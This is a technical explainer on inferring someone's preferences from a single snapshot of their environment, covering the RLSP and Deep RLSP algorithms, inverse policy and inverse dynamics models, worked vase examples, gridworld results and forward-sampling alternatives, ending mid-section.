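# Inferring Preferences from a State with Learned Inverse Dynamics and Inverse Policy Models

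## What a state can reveal about the agent that shaped it

Inferring preferences from the state of the world is a form of reward learning, in which a machine learning system works out what someone wants instead of being given a written specification. The evidence is a snapshot of a place where someone has been acting for a while. The standard example is an intact vase in the middle of a room. If Alice, the room's owner, did not care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now just by walking around. If she wanted it broken, she would certainly have broken it. The remaining explanation is that she wants it intact, and a robot that has just arrived can infer this without having watched her. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) presents this argument, and *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues,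 2019) turns it into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP).

The practical motive comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximise a numerical reward. Such an agent is indifferent to anything the reward leaves out. If Alice rewards her robot only for reaching the purple door, and the vase stands on the shortest path, the robot will knock the vase over. People forget to say that they want their vases intact because their rooms already satisfy that preference, and for the same reason the rooms contain evidence of it. Shah concludes in the dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* that the method is particularly well suited to learning what a robot should leave alone.

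A state that took effort to produce can reveal what someone cared about. A person who walks into a room and finds an elaborate house of cards will move carefully, even if they have never seen one before. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, explain that a house of cards does not build itself, and nobody would have gone to that much trouble without caring about the result. An observer can sometimes infer a task in the same way. A basket of apples near an apple tree suggests that Alice wants apples picked. But the observer can't infer from Alice's room whether she likes walking on the carpet, because the room would look the same if she liked it, disliked it or had no opinion.

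These cases differ in how much the probability of the observed state depends on what the owner wants. Suppose an indifferent Alice has a 5% chance of breaking the vase on any day, and a careful Alice 0.1%. The vase then has a 21% chance of surviving thirty days if Alice is indifferent and a 97% chance if she is careful, so its survival favours care by about 4.5 to 1. After a hundred days the ratio passes 150 to 1. For the carpet, the ratio stays at 1 to 1 however many days pass. Opportunity also matters, because a vase in a corner that Alice never passes is about as likely to survive whether she is indifferent or careful, which makes its survival very weak evidence.

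### States, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a *state* is a complete description of the environment at one moment. In Alice's room, it might consist of the floor cell she stands on and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as step north. The *transition function* $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. If Alice steps into the vase's cell, the vase is broken in the next state, and no later action can make it whole again. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes the state from an observation, which may show only part of it. The basic version of the problem assumes that the observer sees the whole state.

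A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for acting, written as a probability for each action in each state. "Head for the door, but go round the vase" is a policy. When an agent follows a policy, it produces a *trajectory*, an alternating sequence of states and actions:

$$s_{-T},\, a_{-T},\, s_{-T+1},\, \dots,\, a_{-1},\, s_0$$

Time steps are numbered up to 0, which is when the observer arrives. The state $s_0$ is the *observed state*, and the *horizon* $T$ is the number of past steps considered.

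The *reward function* expresses what the agent wants. Most of the work on this problem uses a reward that is linear in features:

$$r(s) = \theta^{\top}\phi(s)$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of numbers, called features, that describe the state, and $\theta$ is a list of weights, one for each feature. Suppose the features are the number of broken vases, whether Alice is at the door, and whether she is on the carpet. With weights of −5, 1 and 0, a state with one broken vase and Alice at the door has a reward of −4. The observer knows the features and has to estimate the weights. A trajectory's *feature counts* are the sums of each feature over its states, and its total reward is the weighted sum of these counts.

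To connect weights with behaviour, the observer also needs some assumption about how well Alice pursues her own reward. A perfectly rational Alice would never slip, and a purely random one would leave a room with no information about her in it. The usual compromise is the *Boltzmann-rational agent*, which Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, write as

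$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably it picks the better option. With $\beta = 1$ and two actions whose values differ by 0.1, the agent takes the better one about 52% of the time. If they differ by 5, it does so more than 99% of the time. Cheap mistakes are therefore common and costly ones rare, so a vase that has survived many chances to break counts as evidence that breaking it would have been costly to Alice.

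*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) uses these pieces to recover a reward from behaviour, usually a set of trajectories. An observer who sees Alice walk round the vase every morning can infer a negative weight on broken vases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that even many trajectories can't reveal the exact reward. For instance, adding the same constant to the reward of every state changes none of Alice's choices over a fixed number of steps. Shah and colleagues keep the IRL framework but use only the last state of the trajectory. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) fits this observed state into the same formula as demonstrations and other feedback, by treating the person as if they had chosen it from all possible states.

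### Running the room backwards

With only the last state to go on, the observer has to fill in the missing past. Shah and colleagues could take every possible past into account because their environments were small grids. In a larger environment there are far too many. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, proposed sampling likely pasts instead, starting at the observed state and stepping backwards in time. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, needs two models for each step:

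- The *inverse policy* $\pi^{-1}(a_t \mid s_{t+1})$ gives the probability of each action that the agent might have taken just before arriving in state $s_{t+1}$.
- The *inverse environment dynamics model* $\mathcal{T}^{-1}(s_t \mid a_t, s_{t+1})$ takes that action and the state that followed, and gives the probability of each state the agent might have been in beforehand.

Suppose the observer finds Alice at the north door, with the vase intact two cells south of her. The inverse policy predicts that her last action was a step north. The inverse environment dynamics model then places her one cell south of the door, with the intact vase directly south of her. The action before that is unlikely to have been another step north, because she would have started in the vase's cell and the vase would be broken. The inverse policy therefore predicts a step east, and the inverse dynamics model moves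 her one cell west. Repeating this pair of predictions $T$ times gives a *backward rollout*, a complete simulated past in which Alice walked around the vase.

The procedure is legitimate because of the Markov property: once $s_{t+1}$ is known, later states and actions hold no further information about what came before it. The probability of a whole past then splits into a product of single backward steps:

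$$p(s_{-T}, a_{-T}, \dots, a_{-1} \mid s_0, \theta) = \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi^{-1}(a_t \mid s_{t+1}, \theta)\; \mathcal{T}^{-1}(s_t \mid a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta)$$

The weights $\theta$ appear on the right because an Alice with different wants would have arrived by a different route. For the inverse policy this is obvious. It is less obvious for the inverse environment dynamics model, which sounds like plain physics in reverse. Bayes' rule shows what goes into it:

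$$\mathcal{T}^{-1}(s_t \mid a_t, s_{t+1}) \propto \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\; \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_t)$$

The first factor describes the environment's physics, while the others describe the agent's habits and how often it was in each state to begin with. *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which presented an early learned model of this type, gives the example of an agent standing next to a wall. It may have stepped towards the wall, or it may already have been there and bumped into it. Suppose the last action was "north", the wall is to the north, and the agent spends equal time in the two candidate cells. If it steps north 90% of the time from the farther cell and pushes against the wall 10% of the time from the nearer one, the odds are nine to one that it came from the farther cell. For an agent in the same environment that pushes against walls as often as it walks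 towards them, the odds are even. Lindner and colleagues give a related example about starting places. If Alice is walking out of San Francisco airport, a good inverse policy should propose one flight if she set out from New York and another if she set out from Tokyo.

### Two models called inverse dynamics

In reinforcement learning and robotics, "inverse dynamics" usually means a model that takes two successive states and returns the action between them. Zhu uses the term this way, as does the survey *Learning from Observation* (2025). The name *action-inferring model* distinguishes this from the inverse dynamics model discussed here. Shah and colleagues used the term in this second sense in 2019, when they wrote of learning "an inverse dynamics model" to simulate the past, which an action-inferring model cannot do. Lindner and colleagues later added the word "environment" to the name and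 explained the difference. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the inverse policy and inverse dynamics models a backward policy and backward dynamics.

| Model | Takes | Returns | In Alice's room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A state | The next action | She is south of the door, so she will step north |
| Forward dynamics model | A state and an action | The next state | She steps north, so she will be at the door |
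| Inverse policy | A state | The action just before it | She is at the door, so she probably stepped north |
| Inverse environment dynamics model | An action and the state after it | The state before the action | She stepped north and is at the door, so she was one cell south |
| Action-inferring model | Two successive states | The action between them | She was one cell south and is now at the door, so she stepped north |

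An action-inferring model needs the earlier state as an input, which an observer with one snapshot lacks. Inferring the action is also often much easier than inferring the earlier state. In *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, Standard Intelligence describes training an action-inferring model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings that contractors had labelled with key presses and mouse movements, then using it to label 11 million hours of video. If a "K" appears on the screen between one frame and the next, the user almost certainly pressed the K key. Working out the whole earlier screen from the key press and the later frame is harder whenever the action has covered or deleted something. Success in inferring actions is therefore weak evidence that anyone can learn the inverse environment dynamics of the same setting. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that even action-inferring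 models become unreliable when several actions lead to the same outcome.

### Why the observer needs to know how the world works

All of this reasoning depends on the transition function. The intact vase is informative because vases break easily and do not mend themselves. If they mended themselves, every owner's vase would soon be intact, and the observer could conclude nothing from it. Dust, by contrast, settles on the vase whatever Alice wants, so a dusty vase is no sign that she likes dust, but an observer who did not know how dust behaves might well conclude that she does.

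Shah and colleagues tested this difficulty with a toy train that runs round a track in Alice's room. The train's position changes constantly without any action from Alice. Because RLSP had the correct transition function, it put no weight on the train's position, but it still inferred that Alice did not want the train broken. People make a similar allowance. According to a review by Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), they readily infer from an orderly scene that somebody has been there, but much less readily when gravity could have produced the order.

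The observer also needs more than a roughly correct model of the dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the standard models of behaviour, including the Boltzmann-rational one, are not robust to even slight errors in the transition function. This result concerns IRL from observed behaviour, but there is little reason to expect an observer with only a single state to do better, since it has less evidence for detecting such errors.

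The observer cannot learn the dynamics from a single state, because one state contains no transitions. That knowledge has to come from a simulator, recorded data, or the observer's own experience of acting in the environment. In a small grid, an accurate transition function is enough, because a program can check every possible previous state and apply Bayes' rule. In a large environment, there are too many possible previous states to list, so the inverse models have to be trained. Lindner and colleagues did this for simulated robots and reported that it was quite hard to train sufficiently good models.

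The usefulness of the approach depends on whether learned inverse policy and inverse environment dynamics models can simulate believable pasts over many steps in complex environments, and on whether model-based reinforcement learning can help. Lindner and Shah call good inverse models, along with good features, the main requirement, and they thought their own plain supervised training was unlikely to work in much bigger environments or on real robots. They were optimistic that advances in model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of how its environment responds to actions and uses it to plan or practise, would apply directly. Most of those advances, however, concern forward models, which predict the next state from only the present state and the action, whereas a backward model must also capture the agent's habits correctly.

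## Calculating the likelihood of one observed state

When an environment is small enough for a program to list all its states, an observer can calculate exactly how probable the observed state is under any set of reward weights. Shah and colleagues built RLSP on this calculation. RLSP takes the observed state $s_0$, the transition function, the features, the horizon $T$, and either Alice's starting state $s_{-T}$ or a probability distribution over possible starting states. It then estimates the weights $\theta$ that best explain why Alice left the room in the observed state.

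Shah and Krasheninnikov motivate the algorithm with a cruder, impractical procedure. It simulates what Alice would do under every possible reward function and keeps the reward functions whose simulations end in something like the observed state. RLSP is based on the same idea, but it avoids trying every reward function by scoring them with a likelihood and improving the score step by step.

### Adding up the possible pasts

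For a given $\theta$, the probability of one complete past $\tau$ is a product of the start, Alice's choices and the environment's responses:

$$p(\tau \mid \theta) = p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The observer saw only the last state, so the likelihood of that state is the sum of this product over every past that ends there:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

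Alice's wants enter only through her policy $\pi_t$, which RLSP derives from $\theta$ using three equations, known as the soft Bellman equations:

$$Q_t(s,a) = \theta^{\top}\phi(s) + \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s')$$

$$V_t(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a)$$

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\big)$$

$Q_t(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$, which is the reward of the present state plus the average value of the states that might follow. $V_t(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ at time $t$. In ordinary planning it would be the value of the best action, but here it is a "soft" maximum over all the actions. If two actions are worth 0 and 5, the soft maximum is 5.01, just above the value of the better one. If both are worth 5, it is 5.69, because the soft maximum also adds value for having a choice. The third equation is the Boltzmann-rational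 policy from the previous section with $\beta$ fixed at 1. Fixing $\beta$ loses no generality, since doubling every weight in $\theta$ has the same effect on behaviour as doubling $\beta$, but it means that RLSP cannot separate how strong Alice's preferences are from how reliably she acts on them.

The calculation starts at the end, with $V_1(s) = 0$ for every state, and works backward to time $-T$. The policy therefore depends on the time, because a mistake can lose Alice more reward when she has many steps left than when she is about to stop.

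These equations come from a standard method called maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives them by finding the most random policy that matches the demonstrator's average feature counts. Without that randomness, one mistake by the demonstrator could make a trajectory impossible under every sensible reward.

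### A vase over two steps

In a small example that illustrates the likelihood, a vase starts intact. At each step Alice acts either carefully or carelessly, and a careless action breaks the vase for good. She can still take both actions after it breaks, but neither has any further effect. The only feature is whether the vase is broken, and $\theta$ is her reward for each step in which it is broken.

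With one step ($T=1$), the careful action leads to a total reward of 0 and the careless one to $\theta$, so the probability of finding the vase intact is

$$p(\text{intact} \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\theta}}$$

This is 0.50 for an indifferent Alice with $\theta = 0$, and 0.88 for a careful Alice with $\theta = -2$.

Two steps give four possible pasts. Gleave and Toyer prove that if the environment is deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This makes the relative probabilities of the four pasts easy to calculate.

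| Alice's two actions | Steps with a broken vase | Weight | Probability at θ = 0 | Probability at θ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, careful | 0 | $1$ | 25% | 85.3% |
| Careful, careless | 1 | $e^{\theta}$ | 25% | 11.5% |
| Careless, careful | 2 | $e^{2\theta}$ | 25% | 1.6% |
| Careless, careless | 2 | $e^{2\theta}$ | 25% | 1.6% |

Only the first past leaves the vase intact, so

$$p(\text{intact} \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\theta}+2e^{2\theta}}$$

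The probability that the vase is intact after two steps is 0.25 for the indifferent Alice and 0.85 for the careful one. The likelihood ratio in favour of the careful Alice is therefore 3.4 to 1, up from about 1.8 to 1 after one step. Extending the same sum to ten steps gives about 860 to 1. The indifferent Alice's chance of sparing the vase halves with every step, while the careful Alice's hardly falls, because she takes more care when more steps remain in which she would regret breaking it. In the two-step case, she is careless 3% of the time on the first step and 12% on the second.

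The factor of 2 in front of $e^{2\theta}$ comes from the two actions still available after an early breakage. If breaking the vase left Alice with fewer actions, the model would predict that she avoids breaking it even at $\theta = 0$, to keep her options open. An observer who describes the available actions incorrectly can therefore mistake this side effect of the model for a preference, or miss a real preference because of it.

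The shortcut in the table fails when actions have random outcomes. Gleave and Toyer show that keeping the same weights and multiplying each path's weight by the probability of its transitions produces a model of a risk-seeking agent. Any path with a high enough reward gets a high probability, however unlikely its transitions, as if the agent could choose the outcomes of its actions. The soft Bellman equations avoid this by averaging over the next state before Alice chooses.

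Summing over pasts in the likelihood also matters. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats the observed state as Alice's choice from all possible states and gives each state the unweighted average reward of the pasts that lead to it. For the two-step vase with $\beta = 1$, this makes the probability of "intact" $1/(1+e^{5\theta/3})$, or 0.50 at $\theta = 0$ and 0.97 at $\theta = -2$. Under this formula, an indifferent Alice would choose an intact vase half the time however many steps she had taken, so the evidence for care could never exceed 2 to 1. The formula makes it easy to compare the observed state with other kinds of feedback, but it discards most of the information in the vase's long survival.

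Even the full likelihood doesn't determine how much Alice cares about the vase. In both formulas above, the probability of an intact vase keeps rising towards 1 as $\theta$ becomes more negative, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is minus infinity. Shah and colleagues therefore add a Gaussian prior over the weights, which makes extreme values implausible. With a prior centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate for the toy vase is −0.40 after one step and −0.73 after two. The evidence makes these estimates negative, but their size depends heavily on the prior.

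### Following the gradient

With one feature, an observer could try many values of $\theta$ and keep the best. With several features this quickly becomes impractical, and RLSP uses gradient ascent instead: it starts from some guess, works out which small change to the weights would raise $\ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$ fastest, makes that change, and repeats. The gradient has a simple form:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\; \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

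The first factor is the probability that $\tau$ happened, given the observed state and the current guess at $\theta$. The second is the gradient that inverse reinforcement learning would use if the observer had watched all of $\tau$. In effect, the observer computes this gradient for every possible past and averages them, weighting each by its probability. The inverse policy and the inverse environment dynamics model describe these same probabilities one step at a time.

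For one trajectory, the gradient is a sum over its steps:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{t=-T}^{-1} g_t(s_t,a_t)$$

$$g_t(s_t,a_t) = \phi(s_t) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t)}\big[\mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s')\big] - \mathcal{F}_t(s_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_t(s)$ is the list of feature counts Alice would be expected to accumulate from state $s$ at time $t$ until time 0 if she followed the policy for the current $\theta$. It appears because it is the gradient of $V_t(s)$. Slightly raising a feature's weight raises the value of a state in proportion to how much of that feature Alice expects to accumulate from there. The first two terms of $g_t$ add up to the feature counts expected once she has taken action $a_t$, and the third is the counts expected before she chooses. The difference measures how far her choice moved her towards or away from each feature.

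In the two-step vase example with $\theta = 0$, Alice's expected number of future steps with a broken vase is 1.25 at the start, 0.5 after one careful action, and 0 after the second. So $g$ is −0.75 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. These add up to a gradient of −1.25, which moves the estimate of $\theta$ down.

Suppose the observer had found the vase broken. Three pasts could explain that, and at $\theta = 0$ they are equally likely. They contain one, two and two steps with a broken vase. The average, 1.67, exceeds the expected 1.25 by 0.42, so the gradient is positive and the estimate of $\theta$ increases. If the current estimate were $\theta = -2$, the past with the late breakage would have a probability of 79%, since Alice would be unlikely to have broken the vase early if she dislikes broken vases. Each update to $\theta$ therefore also changes which pasts seem likely.

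Shah and colleagues had to derive a new trajectory gradient. The usual one, from work by Brian Ziebart and colleagues in 2010, is the demonstrator's actual feature counts minus the counts the model predicts. When outcomes are random, the actual counts depend on luck as well as the demonstrator's choices, and the luck averages out only over many demonstrations. RLSP has only one observed state, so its gradient averages over what could have followed each action. If Alice bumps the table and the vase happens to stay upright, the gradient uses the average outcome of bumping the table rather than the vase's survival. In a deterministic environment, each action has only one possible outcome, and the new gradient reduces to the trajectory's feature counts minus those expected from its starting state.

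### The algorithm

The sum over pasts has far too many terms to calculate one at a time. With five actions and twenty steps, there are about 95 trillion action sequences from each starting state. But many pasts pass through the same states, so a program can store one running total per state and reuse it. Shah compares this use of dynamic programming with value iteration, the textbook method for solving small reinforcement learning problems. Each gradient step has four parts:

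1. Work backwards from time 0 to $-T$ with the soft Bellman equations to get the policy $\pi_t$ for the current $\theta$.

2. Work backwards again to get the expected feature counts, starting from $\mathcal{F}_0(s) = \phi(s)$:

$$\mathcal{F}_{t}(s) = \phi(s) + \sum_{a,\,s'} \pi_{t}(a \mid s)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, \mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s')$$

3. Work forwards from $-T$ to 0, keeping two totals for every state:

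$$p_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,\,a} p_t(s)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)$$

$$G_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,\,a} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \big(p_t(s)\, g_t(s,a) + G_t(s)\big)$$

4. Divide the two totals for the observed state to get the gradient, add the gradient of the log prior, and update $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \frac{G_0(s_0)}{p_0(s_0)}$$

$p_t(s)$ is the probability that Alice is in state $s$ at time $t$. $G_t(s)$ is the sum, over every past that leads to $s$ at time $t$, of that past's probability times its accumulated gradient. It starts at zero because no actions have happened yet. At each step, the term $p_t(s)\,g_t(s,a)$ adds the newest action's contribution, and $G_t(s)$ carries forward the earlier ones. For the intact vase with $T=2$ and $\theta=0$, the final totals are $G_0 = -0.3125$ and $p_0 = 0.25$, and their ratio is again $-1.25$.

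The backward passes compute what Alice would want to do, and the forward pass sums over everything that could have happened. Dividing by $p_0(s_0)$ then restricts the result to the pasts that fit the observation. Despite the algorithm's name, this calculation doesn't simulate a past backwards.

Shah and colleagues also tried an algorithm that estimates a probability distribution over $\theta$. It proposes a random change to the weights, recalculates the likelihood, and accepts or rejects the change depending on whether the new weights make $s_0$ more likely. This was slower and noisier in their early trials, so they did not pursue it. The advantage of a distribution is that it can show which preferences the observed state leaves undecided, whereas RLSP returns a single number for each weight.

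### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds, small environments in which an agent moves between cells. Each gridworld has a true reward, an incomplete specified reward given to the robot, a starting state for Alice and an observed state. The experimenters added the inferred reward to the specified one and measured how much true reward the robot then earned. They did not use the inferred reward alone because it tends to be highest in the observed state, so a robot that maximises it may just stand still.

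The experimenters compared RLSP with three alternatives. The first used only the specified reward. The second added a penalty whenever the features differed from those of the observed state. The third used relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018. It penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. The experimenters tuned the balance between the specified reward and the added term for every method. In the first set of tests, they also gave RLSP Alice's exact starting state.

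| Environment | Specified reward only | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple collection | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, full reward specified | Succeeds | Partly | Partly | Succeeds |
| Batteries, train left out | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
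| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the *room with vase*, RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight, and the robot walked around the vase on its way to the purple door. RLSP also gave carpets a small positive weight that was not in Alice's true reward, because most routes to her door happened to cross a carpet. Both penalty methods also avoided breaking the vase, so this room is evidence only that inference can match them.

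In the *toy train* environment, the robot with the deviation penalty immediately broke the train, because the penalty applied whenever the train moved from its observed position. The robots using relative reachability and RLSP avoided the train.

In *apple collection*, the specified reward is zero, and the observed state is the only hint of a task. Alice started with an empty basket, which now holds two apples. RLSP gave apples in the basket a positive weight and apples on the trees a negative one, and the robot continued harvesting. The penalty methods could not succeed here, because a penalty for change can never give a robot a reason to start a task.

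The *batteries* environment contains a change that Alice wants. The train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery, and the robot can supply one. There were two batteries at the start, but in the observed state only one is left and the train is still running. RLSP gave a positive weight to a running train and a negative weight to the presence of batteries. Alice does not want to get rid of batteries, but the observed state could hardly have ruled this out, because that goal and wanting the train to run lead to nearly the same behaviour. The robot delivered the battery even when its specified reward covered only the door. The other methods penalized using a battery as if it were damage, so they succeeded in the easier version, where the specified reward included the train, only when the penalty was set low.

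These results show that the calculation can recover several kinds of preference from one state. They are weak evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere, because Shah and colleagues designed each world to display one property and supplied the correct dynamics and a short list of relevant features. Relative reachability needs the dynamics but no hand-written features, so its two successes at avoiding side effects in the vase rooms relied on less information.

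### When Alice never went near the vase

RLSP failed in the room with a far-away vase. Alice started in the bottom left corner, and the vase was on the robot's shortest route but far from hers. RLSP gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot broke the vase. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that Alice could only have broken the vase by taking a very long path, so the paths on which she did contributed little to the likelihood.

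The failure disappeared when the experimenters replaced Alice's known starting state with a uniform distribution over all states. From some of those states, her shortest route would have gone through the vase, such as when she walked from the purple door to the black one. The unbroken vase was then evidence that she cared about it, so the robot avoided it.

Less information surprisingly gave a better result, but the improvement deserves some caution. If Alice did start in the corner, the intact vase held almost no evidence about her wishes, and a weight near zero was reasonable. The uniform prior led to the right behaviour because it gave weight to pasts that had not happened. It would also have protected an object Alice had no feelings about, as long as she could plausibly have bumped into it. That bias is sensible for a household robot, but it comes from the prior and not from evidence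 about what Alice wants.

Elsewhere, the uniform prior mostly weakened the inferences. In the room with vase, the penalty on broken vases shrank because many possible starting points gave Alice no chance to break anything. In the two-step example, an intact vase favours care over indifference by 3.4 to 1 if the vase was certainly in reach, but by only 1.5 to 1 if half of the possible starting points put it out of reach. In the apple environment, the weight on apples in the basket also fell, since one or both might have been there from the start.

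The prior over starting states also improved the weight on carpets. With a known start, RLSP had fitted the reward to the few routes consistent with that start, and so wrongly inferred that Alice liked carpets. Averaging over many starting states brought the carpet weight close to its correct value of zero. In the batteries world, however, RLSP now gave a very small, spurious positive weight to the train losing its charge. The robot still harvested apples and delivered the battery, and Shah and colleagues conclude that the prior does not need to be designed carefully. Five small grids are weak evidence for such a general conclusion.

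### Guessing how long Alice has been there

The observer must also choose the horizon $T$, but will rarely know how long Alice has been acting. Shah and colleagues varied the assumed $T$ while keeping her true horizon fixed. They used the uniform prior because, with a known start, a wrong $T$ often made the start and the observed state impossible to reconcile.

Performance fell when the assumed horizon was too short. One or two actions could have served many goals, so the observed state is weak evidence of Alice's goal.

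When the assumed time horizon was too long, RLSP still learned what the robot should leave alone, because a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence of care, but it got worse at learning tasks. Two apples in a basket after a short time suggest that someone has been picking apples, but after 100 steps they suggest that the person could have picked many more and chose not to. RLSP also did worse in the batteries environment, for a different reason. If Alice had been there for 100 steps, the state of the train and the remaining battery would make sense only if she had waited until the 98th step to put the other battery in, and hardly any reward explains that behaviour well.

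Assuming a long horizon appears safe partly because of the test chosen. Alice really did want her vases intact in these rooms, so exaggerating the evidence did no harm. In the toy example, assuming ten steps when she has taken only two inflates the evidence that she is careful from 3.4:1 to 860:1. With the same prior as before, this moves the estimated weight from −0.73 to −1.16. If Alice were indifferent and had not yet broken anything, she would look very careful.

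When the assumed horizon was wrong, the robot performed no worse than it would have with the specified reward alone. But Shah and colleagues warn that this tolerance may be specific to gridworlds. People make long plans with many stages, and an observer whose horizon covers only the last stage could infer a bad reward, especially if it knows little about the initial state.

### What the exact calculation costs

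Storing totals for each state means the program doesn't have to list every past, but at each time step it still has to go through every state, every action and every state that might follow. It repeats all of this whenever $\theta$ changes. The number of states grows very quickly as objects are added to a room. A room with 25 cells for Alice to stand in and one vase, which can be whole or broken, has 50 states. With ten vases it has 25,600, and with thirty it has about 27 billion. A robot whose joints can take any angle has infinitely many states.

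The program uses the transition function to calculate all four of its quantities: the policy, the expected feature counts, the state probabilities and the accumulated gradient. An error in the function therefore affects the estimates of both what Alice wanted and what she did. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that assuming known dynamics and hand-written features is unrealistic. They say the main direction for further work is larger environments, where nobody can list the states or write down the dynamics.

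The expected feature counts $\mathcal{F}$ are the easier of the gradient's two parts to approximate. They depend on what Alice would do from a given state onwards, so an observer with a simulator can estimate them by running her policy forwards repeatedly and averaging the results. The weights on the pasts are harder to approximate because they require trajectories that end in exactly the observed state, and almost no forward simulation ends there in a large environment.

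## Two ways to do without learned inverse models

Training an inverse policy and an inverse environment dynamics model takes data and effort, but is sometimes unnecessary. An observer with a good forward model can use it to sample Alice's possible pasts without learning an inverse model. If the only question is where Alice likes her things to go, a program can predict that from the room's current state without inferring what happened in the past.

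### Simulating forwards and keeping what fits

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to use a forward model, and it resembles the crude procedure that motivated RLSP. The observer simulates Alice pursuing goals drawn at random and keeps only the runs that produce the evidence in the room. The goals whose runs are kept most often are the most probable.

Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, used this method to model how people reason about someone they never saw. Each of their scenes is a 7×7 grid with three possible goals, up to three doors, sometimes a few walls, and a small pile of cookie crumbs. Someone came in through one of the doors and walked to one of the goals, dropping the crumbs on the way. The observer has to infer the door $d$ and the goal $g$ from the scene $s$:

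$$p(d,g \mid s) \propto p(d,g) \sum_{t} p(s \mid t)\; p(t \mid d,g)$$

The sum runs over the trajectories $t$ the person might have taken. The factor $p(t \mid d,g)$ comes from modeling the person as Boltzmann-rational with a reward of $-1$ for every step, so direct routes are by far the most likely. The factor $p(s \mid t)$ is the probability that a trajectory leaves this trace. Since the crumbs were equally likely to fall at any step, it is $1/|t|$ if the route crosses the crumbs and zero otherwise. A five-step route through the crumbs is therefore twice as likely to leave them there as a ten-step route through them.

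Because of the zeros, the method needs many simulations. For a room with 49 cells, Lopez-Brau and colleagues simulated 1,000 trajectories for each of 1,000 sampled pairs of door and goal. That is a million runs, or about 333,000 per goal. More detailed evidence requires far more runs. Suppose the observed state is four numbers, such as positions and speeds, and a run counts as a match if each number falls in the right tenth of its range. If the numbers are independent and evenly spread, one run in 10,000 matches. With twenty numbers, one run in $10^{20}$ does.

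### Tracing paths back from the snapshot

*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen et al., 2023) avoids most of this waste with a technique from computer graphics. To draw a lit room, a program has to add up the light that reaches the camera. Most rays from the lamps never reach it, so rendering programs save time by starting at the camera and following each ray backwards until it reaches a lamp. The paper treats the observed state as the camera and Alice's possible starting places as the lamps.

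In their version of the problem, Alice is walking from an unknown start to an unknown goal $g$, and the observer catches her at some point $x$ on the way. The algorithm estimates $p(x \mid g)$ for each candidate goal, and Bayes' rule turns these estimates into probabilities for the goals. It begins by splitting every path at $x$ into a past and a future:

$$p(x \mid g) = \sum_{\text{pasts}} \sum_{\text{futures}} \frac{p(\text{start})\; p(\text{past} \mid g)\; p(\text{future} \mid g)}{|\text{past}| + |\text{future}|}$$

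The denominator is the length of the whole path because, as in the crumb model, the snapshot could come from any moment of the walk. A forward simulation from $x$ to $g$ gives the part of the path after the snapshot. Sampling backwards from $x$, one state at a time, gives the part before it, so every sampled path passes through the snapshot.

To extend a path further into the past, the algorithm lists the states that could have come just before the current one and picks one at random, favouring those from which Alice would probably have moved here. It picks each predecessor with a probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha P)$, where $P$ is the probability that an Alice who wants $g$ would make that move, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the algorithm favours likely moves. To correct for this bias, it multiplies the path's *importance weight* by $P$ and divides by the probability of the pick.

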